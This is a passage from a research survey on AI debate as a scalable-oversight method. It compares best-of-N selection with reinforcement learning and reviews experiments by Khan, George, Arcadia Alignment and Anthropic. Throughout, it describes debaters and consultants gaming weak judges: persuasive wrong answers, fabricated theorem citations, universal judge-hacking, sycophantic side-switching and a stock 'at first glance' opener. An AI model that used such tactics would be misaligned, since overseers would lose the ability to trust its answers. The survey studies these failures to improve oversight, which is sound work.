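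Judge accuracy had a strong positive correlation with the debaters' ratings. The correlation also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 judged the same debates, although GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge throughout. The debaters became more useful to the judge even though the selection procedure did not use the correct answers. The table gives judge accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants that chose the best of 16 drafts.

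| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Part of the trend comes from differences between the underlying models rather than from selection. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, and a better model probably also understands the story better. Accuracy still rose with persuasiveness when the researchers compared only best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, but this only partly separates the effect of selection from that of the model.

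The quotation tool may explain why persuasiveness helped the judge. Within each model family, debaters that used best-of-N or critiques quoted more verified text. In a separate test, judges were more accurate when debaters could use only quotations, and less accurate when they could use only arguments. The story usually contains better evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one, so a debater that uses quotations better should gain more when arguing for the right answer. Khan and colleagues say their results are limited to settings where debaters can supply verified evidence.

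### Consultants under the same pressure

Selection had the opposite effect in consultancy. As consultants chose from more drafts, they persuaded the judge more often and the judge's accuracy fell. Half of the consultants defend the wrong answer, so if w_R is how often the judge believes a consultant with the right answer and w_W how often it believes one with the wrong answer, then

accuracy = ½ w_R + ½ (1 − w_W) = ½ + ½ (w_R − w_W).

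Accuracy therefore falls whenever selection helps wrong consultants more than right ones. In a hypothetical example, if w_R rises from 0.90 to 0.95 while w_W rises from 0.60 to 0.80, accuracy drops from 65% to 57.5%, even though consultants on both sides have become more persuasive. If consultants always won, accuracy would be 50%. Debate has no such limit, because only one side can win, and the debater with the right answer can in principle win every time.

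Consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from this selection than those arguing for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and poorly for false ones, which leaves more room for sampling to improve the false arguments. If so, comparing debate and consultancy at a single skill level understates the difference between them, because a consultancy that looks safe when arguments aren't selected gets worse as the consultant improves.

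### Doubts about the strongest debaters

The trend is least certain among the strongest debaters, which matter most for predicting the effects of training. Going from 16 drafts to 32 did not make GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive, but Khan and colleagues also raised the temperature for the 32-draft version, which may have produced more bad drafts along with more variety. The experiments tested only a fairly modest level of optimization.

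The result also depends on which model scores the drafts. When the researchers used the base version of GPT-4 instead of GPT-4-Turbo to choose drafts, but kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. They reused the ratings from the original tournament, which may not apply to debaters with a different scorer. But the simplest explanation is that some of the benefit came from choosing arguments that suited this particular judge.

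Experiments with human judges provide little evidence that selection itself helps. Before the main human experiment, Khan and colleagues ran a series of smaller ones with GPT-4 debaters, starting with single drafts and later using selection and critiques. Across all of these experiments, including the main one, people's accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%. The questions debated differed each time, and accuracy had little room to improve, since the researchers put the accuracy of people who had read the story at 89% or more.

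Human judges were clearly less accurate with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5 with sixteen, than with GPT-4-Turbo. They were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, although Claude's rating was 139 points higher than GPT-3.5's. These results do not show that choosing from more drafts made the same model more helpful to people. Better debaters might still improve human accuracy, since in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

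### Fine-tuned judges and an odd best-of-4 result

Khan and colleagues found little benefit from debate when they removed the hidden story. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate beat the other ways of prompting GPT-4 on only one of ten benchmarks. Claude 2 didn't benefit from judging GPT-4's debates. They suspected that Claude 2, the weaker judge, could not reason well enough about the arguments.

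In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024), Charlie George and colleagues tried to fix this by training the judge. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick the most plausible wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned one judge on 500 debate transcripts labelled with the correct answers, and a second, "blind" judge on the same questions without the debates. Comparing the two shows whether the debates help beyond what a judge learns from practising on the questions.

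The debaters were copies of GPT-4o. In the best-of-4 version, each debater wrote four responses at every turn, and another copy of GPT-4o ranked them using step-by-step reasoning and kept the best. These are the judges' scores on 1,000 test questions.

| | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge, no debate | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debate, one draft | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| Debate, best of four drafts | 75.2% | 79.8% |

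Reading a debate improved both judges by four to six points, and selecting among four drafts seemed to add two points for GPT-3.5 and half a point for GPT-4o mini. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so either gain from selection could easily be due to chance.

Choosing the most persuasive of four speeches also failed to raise the debater's Elo rating, which is odd because the purpose of the selection is to win more debates. If the best-of-4 debater doesn't win more often than the ordinary one, then any difference in judge accuracy between them can't show what happens when debaters get better at winning. When a commenter raised this, George agreed that it was strange but replied that the difference in ratings was not significant. A mismatch between scorer and judge may explain the result, as in Khan and colleagues' test with the base version of GPT-4.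 An ordinary GPT-4o ranked the speeches, but the judge was a much weaker model that evaluated debates differently because of its fine-tuning.

Across different debater models, accuracy did rise with Elo. The commenter suggested that this might only be because the judge was trained on GPT-4o's debates. The weaker the debater, the less its debates would resemble that training data, so the judge might do worse on them. George answered that the ratings stayed about the same with an untrained judge. This supports the ranking of the debaters but doesn't explain why accuracy rose with Elo. When George and colleagues trained judges on debates from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, debate no longer helped, and they presume that the judges had learned to ignore the debates.

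### Selecting the answers themselves

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided which answers the debaters would defend, so selection could improve the arguments for an answer but not the answer itself. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment selected among answers as well, which let it measure proposer accuracy, the quantity that training is meant to improve. It also replaced the placeholder with real replies by sampling many possible debates about each question and determining which answers survived.

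Claude Sonnet 4.6 played every debating role in the main experiments. For each question it wrote 50 solutions, then 50 critiques of each solution, then 20 rebuttals to each critique, which makes 50,000 complete debates. A weaker open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether the solution was correct. It had to answer "yes" or "no" at once, with no room to reason, and its score for a debate was

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

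where P is the probability it gave to each word. Reading the probabilities gives a score on a continuous scale, while counting a few yes-or-no verdicts would leave many solutions tied. The prompts told the critic to attack the solution and never concede, and told the proposer to defend it and never concede. This critic is therefore adversarial in a way that Elasky and colleagues' critic, which could agree with the proposer, was not.

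### The selection rule

Arcadia Alignment calculated the outcome of best-of-n selection exactly instead of drawing n responses from the pool at random. Rank the N responses in a pool from worst to best, so that r = N is the best. If the n draws are with replacement, meaning that the same response can come up twice, the response ranked r is the one kept with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that all n draws have rank r or lower, and the second is the probability that they all rank below r. Subtracting the second from the first gives the probability that r is the highest rank drawn.

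In a pool of 50, the top response has a 2% chance of being selected at n = 1, like every other response. At n = 10 its chance is 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or 18%, and at n = 20 it is 33%. The chance that one of the top five is selected at n = 10 is 65%. Best-of-10 selection therefore strongly favours the better responses but does not always choose the best one. Researchers can apply any strength of selection to the same pool by changing n, without generating new responses.

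The procedure works from the inside of the debate outward. The strength of selection is n for the proposer and m for the critic.

1. For each solution, rank its critiques by how far they lower the judge's score, and use the formula with m to give each critique a probability.
2. Average the judge's scores using those probabilities. The result is the solution's value against that critic.
3. Rank the solutions by value and use the formula with n to give each solution a probability.
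4. Add up the probabilities of the solutions that are actually correct. The total is the proposer accuracy.

If there are rebuttals, an earlier step does the same for them, favouring those that raise the judge's score. This is a softened version of a min-max calculation, in which the proposer looks for the answer that scores highest against the most damaging critique.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has only two solutions in its pool, one wrong and one right, and each has three critiques. The numbers are invented.

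| | Judge alone | Score after each critique | Average critic (m = 1) | Best-of-2 critic (m = 2) | Strongest critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Right solution | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

For the column with m = 2, the formula gives the most damaging critique a probability of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the weakest 1/9. The wrong solution's value is then (5 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.80) / 9, or 0.44.

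Without a critic, the judge scores the wrong solution higher, and selecting the best of several samples produces a simple case of judge hacking. At n = 1, the proposer picks either solution with equal probability. At n = 10, it picks the higher-scoring, wrong solution with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. Its expected score from the judge rises from 0.80 to 0.90, while its accuracy falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

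In this example, adding an average critic puts the right solution ahead, 0.65 to 0.55, and at n = 10 the proposer is then right 99.9% of the time. Replacing the average critic with the strongest one widens the lead from 0.10 to 0.30 but doesn't change the order, so the proposer's choice stays the same.

The wrong solution would still have been ahead if the average critic had lowered its score only to 0.70, and only a stronger critic would have reversed the order. If the right solution's scores after the three critiques had been 0.70, 0.70 and 0.28, it would have led by 0.56 to 0.55 against the average critic, but the strongest critic would have put the wrong solution ahead by 0.30 to 0.28. Selection depends only on the order of the values, so a critic that widens the right answer's lead does not change which answer is selected.

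### Overfitting to the judge and its repair

Arcadia Alignment ran the main experiment on 28 questions from three datasets. LiveCodeBench contains competitive-programming problems. ARC-AGI-1 is an earlier version of the grid puzzles in Elasky and colleagues' study. MiniF2F contains mathematical theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved sometimes but no more than 60% of the time, because selection can't help when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

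| | LiveCodeBench | ARC-AGI-1 | MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select solutions by the judge's score alone | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Signs of judge hacking |
| Add a critic | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| Add a rebuttal as well | Accuracy rises further | Accuracy rises further | Accuracy falls |
| Optimize the critic or rebuttal | No detectable gain | No detectable gain | No detectable gain |
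| Debate compared with more thinking by the proposer | Debate is better | Debate is better | Thinking is better |

On LiveCodeBench, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer more convincing but less accurate, as in the worked example. Adding a critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy. On ARC-AGI-1, the same judge's scores were a good guide to correctness, so a weak judge does not always lead to hacking. When there is no hacking, a critic has less to correct. Proposer accuracy can rise even when the judge makes many mistakes, as long as it scores right solutions higher than wrong ones on average.

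Rebuttals helped on the puzzles and the programming problems, but on miniF2F they increased the proposer's win rate and reduced its accuracy, which means the proposer defended wrong proofs more successfully than right ones. The judge must decide without running Lean, so perhaps it cannot tell whether a confident account of what a proof step does is true, though Arcadia Alignment doesn't test this. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed the judge's verdicts, so rebuttals may matter more when the critic is told to attack every solution, including the correct ones.

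Debate adds a lot of text, and the extra computation alone might improve results. To test this, the researchers generated new solutions from Sonnet 4.6 with a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal together. Accuracy improved on all three datasets, but debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, while extra thinking did better on miniF2F. On two of the three datasets, selecting among the new solutions by the judge's score still led to overfitting, so the extra thinking did not make the judge harder to fool.

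The control matches the length of only one debate, but the value of each solution comes from 50 critiques, or from 1,000 exchanges when rebuttals are included. Some of debate's advantage could come from this much larger number of samples.

The main pattern held with other models as debaters and judges. It also held on 30 more questions, which the researchers chose at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. In another test on LiveCodeBench, they let the judge reason before its verdict and sampled it eight times per debate. The judge became better at scoring solutions when there was no critic, but little else changed.

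### Why a stronger critic made no difference

Optimizing only the proposer worked about as well as optimizing both sides. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on each player improving in response to the other. However, the experiment was not very sensitive and could have missed a benefit from optimizing the critic. Mild optimization of the critic barely changes the order of the solutions, while strong optimization can change it more but makes the result noisy, because it then depends on a handful of critiques. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, optimizing the critic seemed to help slightly once the proposer was also under strong selection, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the effect was real. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic might matter on harder questions, or once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary critic.

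A stronger critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, which the researchers attribute to the critic finding a specific input on which the program fails. On another question, about choosing machines for a production line, the critic could not find such an input even in its best critique, and optimizing it reduced accuracy.

One published example is less reassuring than the paper suggests. The problem asks for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which fits the sample case in the problem but is wrong in general. A weak critique left the judge's score at 0.59, and a strong one lowered it to zero. Both critiques tested the case N = 2, M = 1, for which the formula gives 6. The weak critique's own calculation of the average also gave 6, so it concluded that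 the formula matched, while the strong critique's calculation gave 4, so it concluded that the formula was wrong.

The true answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the end of the first arm and four more on average to get from there to the end of the other. Neither critique had the right number. The winning critique's wrong number happened to disagree with the formula, and the judge accepted it completely. A similar mistake could just as easily have led the judge to reject a correct formula. Selecting the most damaging of 50 critiques favours sound counterexamples only if the judge can tell them from unsound ones, and a judge that answers in a single word has little chance to check.

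### Many critiques or one strong critique

The finding that an ordinary critic is enough needs some qualification, because the calculation represents an ordinary critic by an average over 50 critiques. If each solution in the worked example received only one critique, chosen at random, the wrong solution would rank higher one time in three, whenever it received the critique that left it at 0.80. Averaging over all three critiques removes this error without making any of them stronger.

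In a follow-up comment on the post, a researcher separated the two effects by using the same number of extra critiques either to average the judge's scores or to find the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect, while searching for the most damaging critique had very little, except on LiveCodeBench with both a critic and rebuttals. The researcher also reported that scoring solutions in this debate-like way beat a majority vote by about 20 points. The critiques therefore contain information that a majority vote misses, but most of the benefit comes from combining many opinions and little from competition between the players.

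This affects how the null result applies to training, because a run that samples one critique per solution would give the proposer a much noisier reward than this calculation does. The noise might average out over many steps.

### Limits of the experiment

To limit costs, the main experiments used Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, so the critic had to start listing flaws before checking whether there were any. It often listed several, retracted them and only then reached a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust it. A critic that could reason first might be considerably better, and optimizing it might bring a larger benefit. The researchers didn't test how sensitive the results are to the wording of the prompts, and they say they used too few questions to support broad conclusions.

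All three datasets have answers that a program can check. Arcadia Alignment began with them, reasoning that a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on tasks that are harder to check. Success on them is weaker evidence about those tasks, because competing programs and proofs often have a decisive flaw that a critic can point to, while a literature review may not.

Selection also treats each question separately. It can find a wrong program that fools the judge on one problem, if Sonnet 4.6 wrote one in its 50 attempts. Arcadia Alignment fears that reinforcement learning might discover a style of argument that works on every problem and use it more and more often, which selection can't do.

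## What sampling from a fixed model can reveal about training

Selecting the best of several samples and training with reinforcement learning both shift a model's output toward what the judge rewards, so selection is a plausible substitute for training. But only training changes the model that produces the next samples, and most objections to the substitution concern what happens as the model changes.

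### How far selection moves the output

Let π₀ be the released model, treated as a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt, and let π be the distribution after selection or training. Researchers measure how far π has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is estimated by sampling many responses from the new distribution, working out how many times more likely each has become, and averaging the logarithms of those factors. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat means that a typical response has become about 2.7 times more likely.

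For best-of-N the calculation is short. If no two responses have the same score, each has a rank u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and a single sample from π₀ is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of N samples lands below u only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ. Its density at u is therefore N × uᴺ⁻¹. Since π₀ has density 1 everywhere, this is also the factor by which selection makes a response of rank u more likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

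KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The very best responses become N times more likely. The second term appears because the selected response is usually somewhat worse than the best possible one.

| N | KL in nats | Typical increase in likelihood | Highest possible win rate over one fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 times | 80% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.1 times | 91% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 7.7 times | 95% |

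The last column uses a result that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. The selected response outscores a fresh sample from π₀ at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because the fresh sample is as likely to score highest as each of the other N draws from the same model. This win rate compares two responses to the same prompt using the scorer that was used for selection, so it is not a win rate in debates.

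Beirami and colleagues also show that the KL formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the N samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, which is generally true of long speeches but not of short multiple-choice answers.

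Each round of selection adds to the debater's divergence from the fixed model. A debater that keeps the best of 16 drafts in each of three rounds, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, diverges by about 1.8 nats per round and 5.5 nats over the debate.

### Why the two methods should agree at first

Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to π₀. The training objective is then the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximizes this objective is

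π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward for response y. Like selection, this formula takes the responses that π₀ already produces and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. The weights differ, since best-of-N uses only the order of the scores and the exponential also uses their size. In a small example with three possible responses, Beirami and colleagues found that the two methods produced visibly different distributions but almost the same win rate for a given divergence.

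This is the main theoretical reason to expect selection to predict training. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to succeed in reinforcement learning. However, the formula describes the ideal solution to the training problem. A real run may approach that solution through thousands of small changes to the weights, but it can only reinforce responses it has sampled.

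### Overoptimization under selection and under training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, directly compared sampling from a fixed model with training it. To avoid the expense of human ratings, they treated the scores of a large, 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences and optimized a language model against each proxy. In debate, the proxy corresponds to the judge's score and the gold reward to whether the answer is correct.

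The gold reward rose at first and later fell, under both methods. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold reward, α describes the early improvement, and β describes the later damage. Each method has its own α and β, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. Under selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The logarithm makes the decline more gradual under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the curve for selection using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

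One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. At N = 30,000, the gold score recovered with an answer about potholes. Results for a single question are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

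Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would favor some responses because of their noise, but a higher proxy score would still mean a higher true reward on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. They do not expect their curves to apply to a model that deliberately manipulates the proxy, because their models were too weak to do so.

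### Equal KL and equal win rate

In these experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than selection to reach the same reward, partly because KL divergence measures every change in the output, including changes of style that do not affect the reward. A training run with a KL divergence of 10 nats has therefore not necessarily optimized harder than best-of-20, which has a divergence of about 2 nats. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

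Selection and reinforcement learning looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. For debate, this suggests comparing selection and training at the same win rate, with the same judge and opponent. Some differences remained, since reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to achieve the same gold reward but later reached a higher peak. If debate behaves similarly, selection will overestimate results early in training and underestimate the best result training can reach. That is an assumption, because their experiments had no opponent.

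*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. That study used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold rewards. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cases in which the true reward fell as soon as selection began, with no initial improvement, because the proxy favored responses with lower true reward.

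Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a proxy can withstand. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence. Beyond a point, moving further from π₀ brings no benefit without more data. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain can never exceed σ√(2K), however good the scorer. At the 1.40 nats of best-of-10, that ceiling is 1.67σ. A perfect scorer choosing from ten samples would gain about 1.54σ, so selection makes efficient use of its divergence.

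Aouad and colleagues found the same dependence on M under best-of-N and under exponential reweighting, which they describe as an idealized form of reinforcement learning. But they applied the exponential weights to the same 8,192 responses per prompt that they used for selection. The agreement supports the theory that both methods reweight π₀ in similar ways, but it cannot show whether a model whose weights change would find responses outside that sample. The researchers leave actual training to future work. A prompted debate judge has no equivalent of M, so the formula can't be used to estimate when such a judge will start to fail.

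### Tactics too rare to select

Best-of-N can return only responses that the base model π₀ produces, and it makes any response at most N times more likely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that whether selection finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability in the base model and the number of draws. If some judge-fooling tactics are very rare in π₀ and training can make them common, a protocol could look safe under selection but fail under training.

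Suppose a tactic always fools the judge and π₀ uses it once in 10,000 responses. Best-of-10 sampling would produce it on about one question in a thousand (1 − 0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%). A small training run might sample 51,200 debates (100 steps with 512 debates each). The tactic would then appear about five times even if its probability never changed, and the chance of at least one appearance is over 99%.

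Training reinforces each of those successes. On average, the tactic would first appear around step 20. If every later step multiplied its odds by 1.1, a rate invented for illustration, about 17% of responses would use it by the end of the run. Training might also miss the tactic, since a few successes among tens of thousands of debates can get lost in the noise. But training can reach much rarer tactics by reinforcing milder versions first. A model that almost never invents a theorem may sometimes overstate one, and rewarding each overstatement makes invention more likely.

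*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates what selection does with rare behaviour.

In that study, a selector model chose among candidate actions at each turn of an agent's task. A judge model labelled only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking, and hacking was no more common with selection than without it. This result is reassuring about selection but is much weaker evidence about training on the same reward, because the selector had so few examples of hacking to favour.

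The rarity argument applies more strongly to averages than to individual samples. Arcadia Alignment generated 70,000 critiques for its 28 main questions. A style of critique with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about seven times. It would barely affect the average results, but someone reading the highest-scoring critiques might notice it.

### One trick for every question

Training updates the same weights on every question, so rewarding a tactic on one question makes similar tactics more likely on others. Selecting among samples from a fixed model leaves the weights unchanged, so a success on one question does not affect the samples for the next. If the judge has a weakness that applies across questions, such as trusting a confident tone, training can lead the debater to exploit it regularly instead of occasionally. Arcadia Alignment calls this "universal judge-hacking".

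Selection can still reveal some of these weaknesses. If a confident tone is common in π₀ and the judge likes it, best-of-10 will favour confident responses on every question, and the bias will show up in the results. But selection cannot carry a trick over to questions where none of the samples contains it, as training can. The objection is therefore most serious for tricks that are rare in π₀, which are already hard to find by sampling. Training can also spread good habits. A proposer that learns to test its programs on small inputs may improve on every programming problem, and selection would not show that improvement either.

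### An opponent that does not learn

In self-play, both debaters change during training. A tactic that wins at step 50 may lose at step 200 because the opponent has learned to answer it, and that answer may create a new weakness. The result can depend on which side learns faster. Selecting better samples can make either side stronger, but all the samples still come from the fixed model π₀, so neither debater learns to respond to the other's new habits.

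Because of this limitation, selection can underestimate or overestimate how well debate would work in training. Suppose the proposer wins by citing theorems that do not exist, and the prompted critic rarely checks citations. Under selection, the judge will be fooled. In training, a critic rewarded for exposing false citations might start checking them, and the tactic would stop working. Debate could then succeed in training despite failing under selection. Debate could also do worse in training than under selection, because the critic might learn that vague but forceful accusations work just as well against correct answers.

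### Debaters that argue falsehoods badly

The last objection is that judge accuracy in prompted debates may overstate judge accuracy after training. Truth seems to have an advantage in prompted debates. If models argue poorly for claims they do not believe, the judge can use that weakness to find the right answer. But training rewards models for winning regardless of what they believe, so it may teach them to argue equally well for falsehoods.

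Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested the premise about belief with four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer. To measure a model's belief, they asked each question five times, took the most common answer and checked whether it stayed the same when they paraphrased the question. Of 300 questions, 145 passed this check for all four models. The models then argued both sides before a Claude 3.5 Haiku judge, and every model had a higher Elo rating when it defended the position it believed. They had the same advantage in consultancy.

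The judge's opinions could explain much of this result. In repeated simultaneous debates on the same question, with different debaters on each side, the judge chose the same position 84.5% of the time. If the debaters tend to share the judge's opinions, as language models often might, a debater defending its own belief will usually also defend the judge's. A better test would use questions on which the debater and judge disagree. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably mattered and that their measure of the debaters' beliefs is weak.

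When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. This finding also complicates the idea that models are simply bad at arguing against their beliefs. The questions had no correct answers, so the study could not measure judge accuracy.

Letting models choose their side may not keep them honest either. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, models often switched to the judge's position when the prompt described a judge whose views conflicted with theirs, but rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge. These models had not been trained to debate, so the tendency to side with the judge was already present in π₀.

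Selection can test this objection better than the others because it can improve false arguments as well as true ones. Khan and colleagues found that consultants defending wrong answers gained more from selection than those defending right ones, as we would expect if the objection is right. But sixteen drafts may not be enough to find the best false arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* concludes that researchers need to put more optimization pressure on debaters to find out whether dishonest ones have winning strategies, and that this may become practical only once AI systems can debate well.

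### Three types of inference-only experiment

The simplest type of inference-only experiment runs ordinary debates and measures how well the judge's verdicts or scores match the truth. These measurements describe π₀, but they can also show which way training will push at the start. Under the exponential formula above, a slight increase in optimization pressure changes proposer accuracy at a rate equal to

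Cov(correctness, judge's score),

the covariance between the two over samples from π₀ for the same question. If correct solutions to a question score higher on average than wrong ones, accuracy initially rises.

A judge can be accurate overall even when the covariance between its scores and correctness is zero within each question. Suppose 90% of the solutions to an easy question are correct and the judge gives every solution 0.9, while 10% of the solutions to a hard question are correct and the judge gives every solution 0.1. If the judge accepts every score above 0.5, it is right 90% of the time, but it has only recognized which question is easy. Because it gives all solutions to the same question the same score, neither selection nor this form of training would improve the answers.

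A more demanding experiment samples many debates and reweights them, using best-of-N or the exponential formula, to show what happens as optimization pressure increases. This takes a lot of compute as debates get longer.

Researchers can also let the model adapt without changing its weights. They can show a debater its earlier debates and the verdicts and ask it to do better, or search for prompts that win more often. These methods can produce behaviour that ordinary sampling almost never would. However, a model that reads about its past losses and reasons about how to persuade the judge learns differently from one whose weights change after each reward, so it may discover different tactics.

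All three types should agree about the first direction of training. How well the last two predict its later course is unknown.

### Starting points and rules

How long an inference-only finding lasts during training may depend on what produced it. The debaters' prompts and original weights determine where training starts. The rules of the debate, including the order of speeches, what each debater can see, the judge's criteria and how verdicts become rewards, determine how the debaters change from there. A prompt that makes the critic more careful may raise accuracy at first, but its effect can fade if the rewards favour a different style, whereas a flaw in the rules continues to affect the debaters at every training step.

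Speaking order is an example of such a flaw. Carro and colleagues found that when debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. A better prompt for the first speaker might hide this bias in an inference-only experiment, but training would still reward the second speaker for exploiting the last word.

The debaters' initial prompts and weights can still matter in the long run. If a debate game has one stable outcome in which the critic is accurate and another in which it attacks everything, the starting point may decide which one the debaters reach. Short training runs are especially sensitive to the starting point because they may end before its effect fades.

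## Debaters and consultants trained on preference pairs

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes the earliest attempt to train language models as debaters for scalable oversight. Training made the debaters more persuasive but did not clearly improve the judge's accuracy. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained a much smaller model on pairs of its own speeches and found a small improvement in the judge's accuracy.

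### Anthropic's first training runs

Radhakrishnan used fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 as debaters and judge, on QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing its opponent's, because in earlier work at Anthropic models had failed to engage with each other and lost coherence over several rounds. He first ran inference-only experiments to find out with little effort whether training was worth trying. They met both of his conditions: the debaters argued sensibly for wrong answers as well as right ones, and best-of-N selection raised their Elo ratings.

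The training itself used reinforcement learning, not preference pairs. A speech's reward was the judge's logit for its answer minus the judge's logit for the other answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds. If the judge gave answer A 80% and answer B 20%, the reward was log 4 (about 1.39) for A's speech and −1.39 for B's. One model wrote both speeches, so every debate trained it toward the winning speech and away from the losing one.

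The debaters' Elo ratings rose over 50 training steps. Selecting among sampled arguments raised them further at each stage, so training had not yet achieved all the improvement available from sampling. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge to predict the correct answers from the debates. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A blind judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the judge that saw the debates had become better at evaluating arguments.

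Those averages pool debaters of every strength, so they measure the effect of training the judge. When Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings, he found that their strength had no strong effect for any version of the judge. He suspected that the models were not yet capable enough. The experiment may also have been too small, since an accuracy figure from 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. Another possibility is that stronger debaters weren't giving the judge more evidence, because the amount they quoted from the story stayed roughly constant during training.

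In a comment below the post, Radhakrishnan describes a mild case of judge hacking. Before he began training the judge, debaters with the wrong answer learned to open by conceding that the other answer might look right "at first glance". This opening swayed the judge, so the debaters used it every time. Training the judge alongside them solved the problem, presumably because a judge trained on correct answers soon learns that the phrase accompanies wrong ones. This remedy needs questions with known answers. Anthropic planned to train the judge on such questions, then freeze it before moving the debaters to a new task.

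### A judge trained on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues kept their judge fixed while the debaters trained, so they needed one that was reliable from the start. They chose GPT-4-Turbo but found that it gave overconfident probabilities, mostly near 0 or 1. This matters little for picking a winner, but it makes the probabilities a poor reward because a slightly better speech may barely raise them. The model also tended to agree with consultants, which would have made consultancy too easy for debate to outperform.

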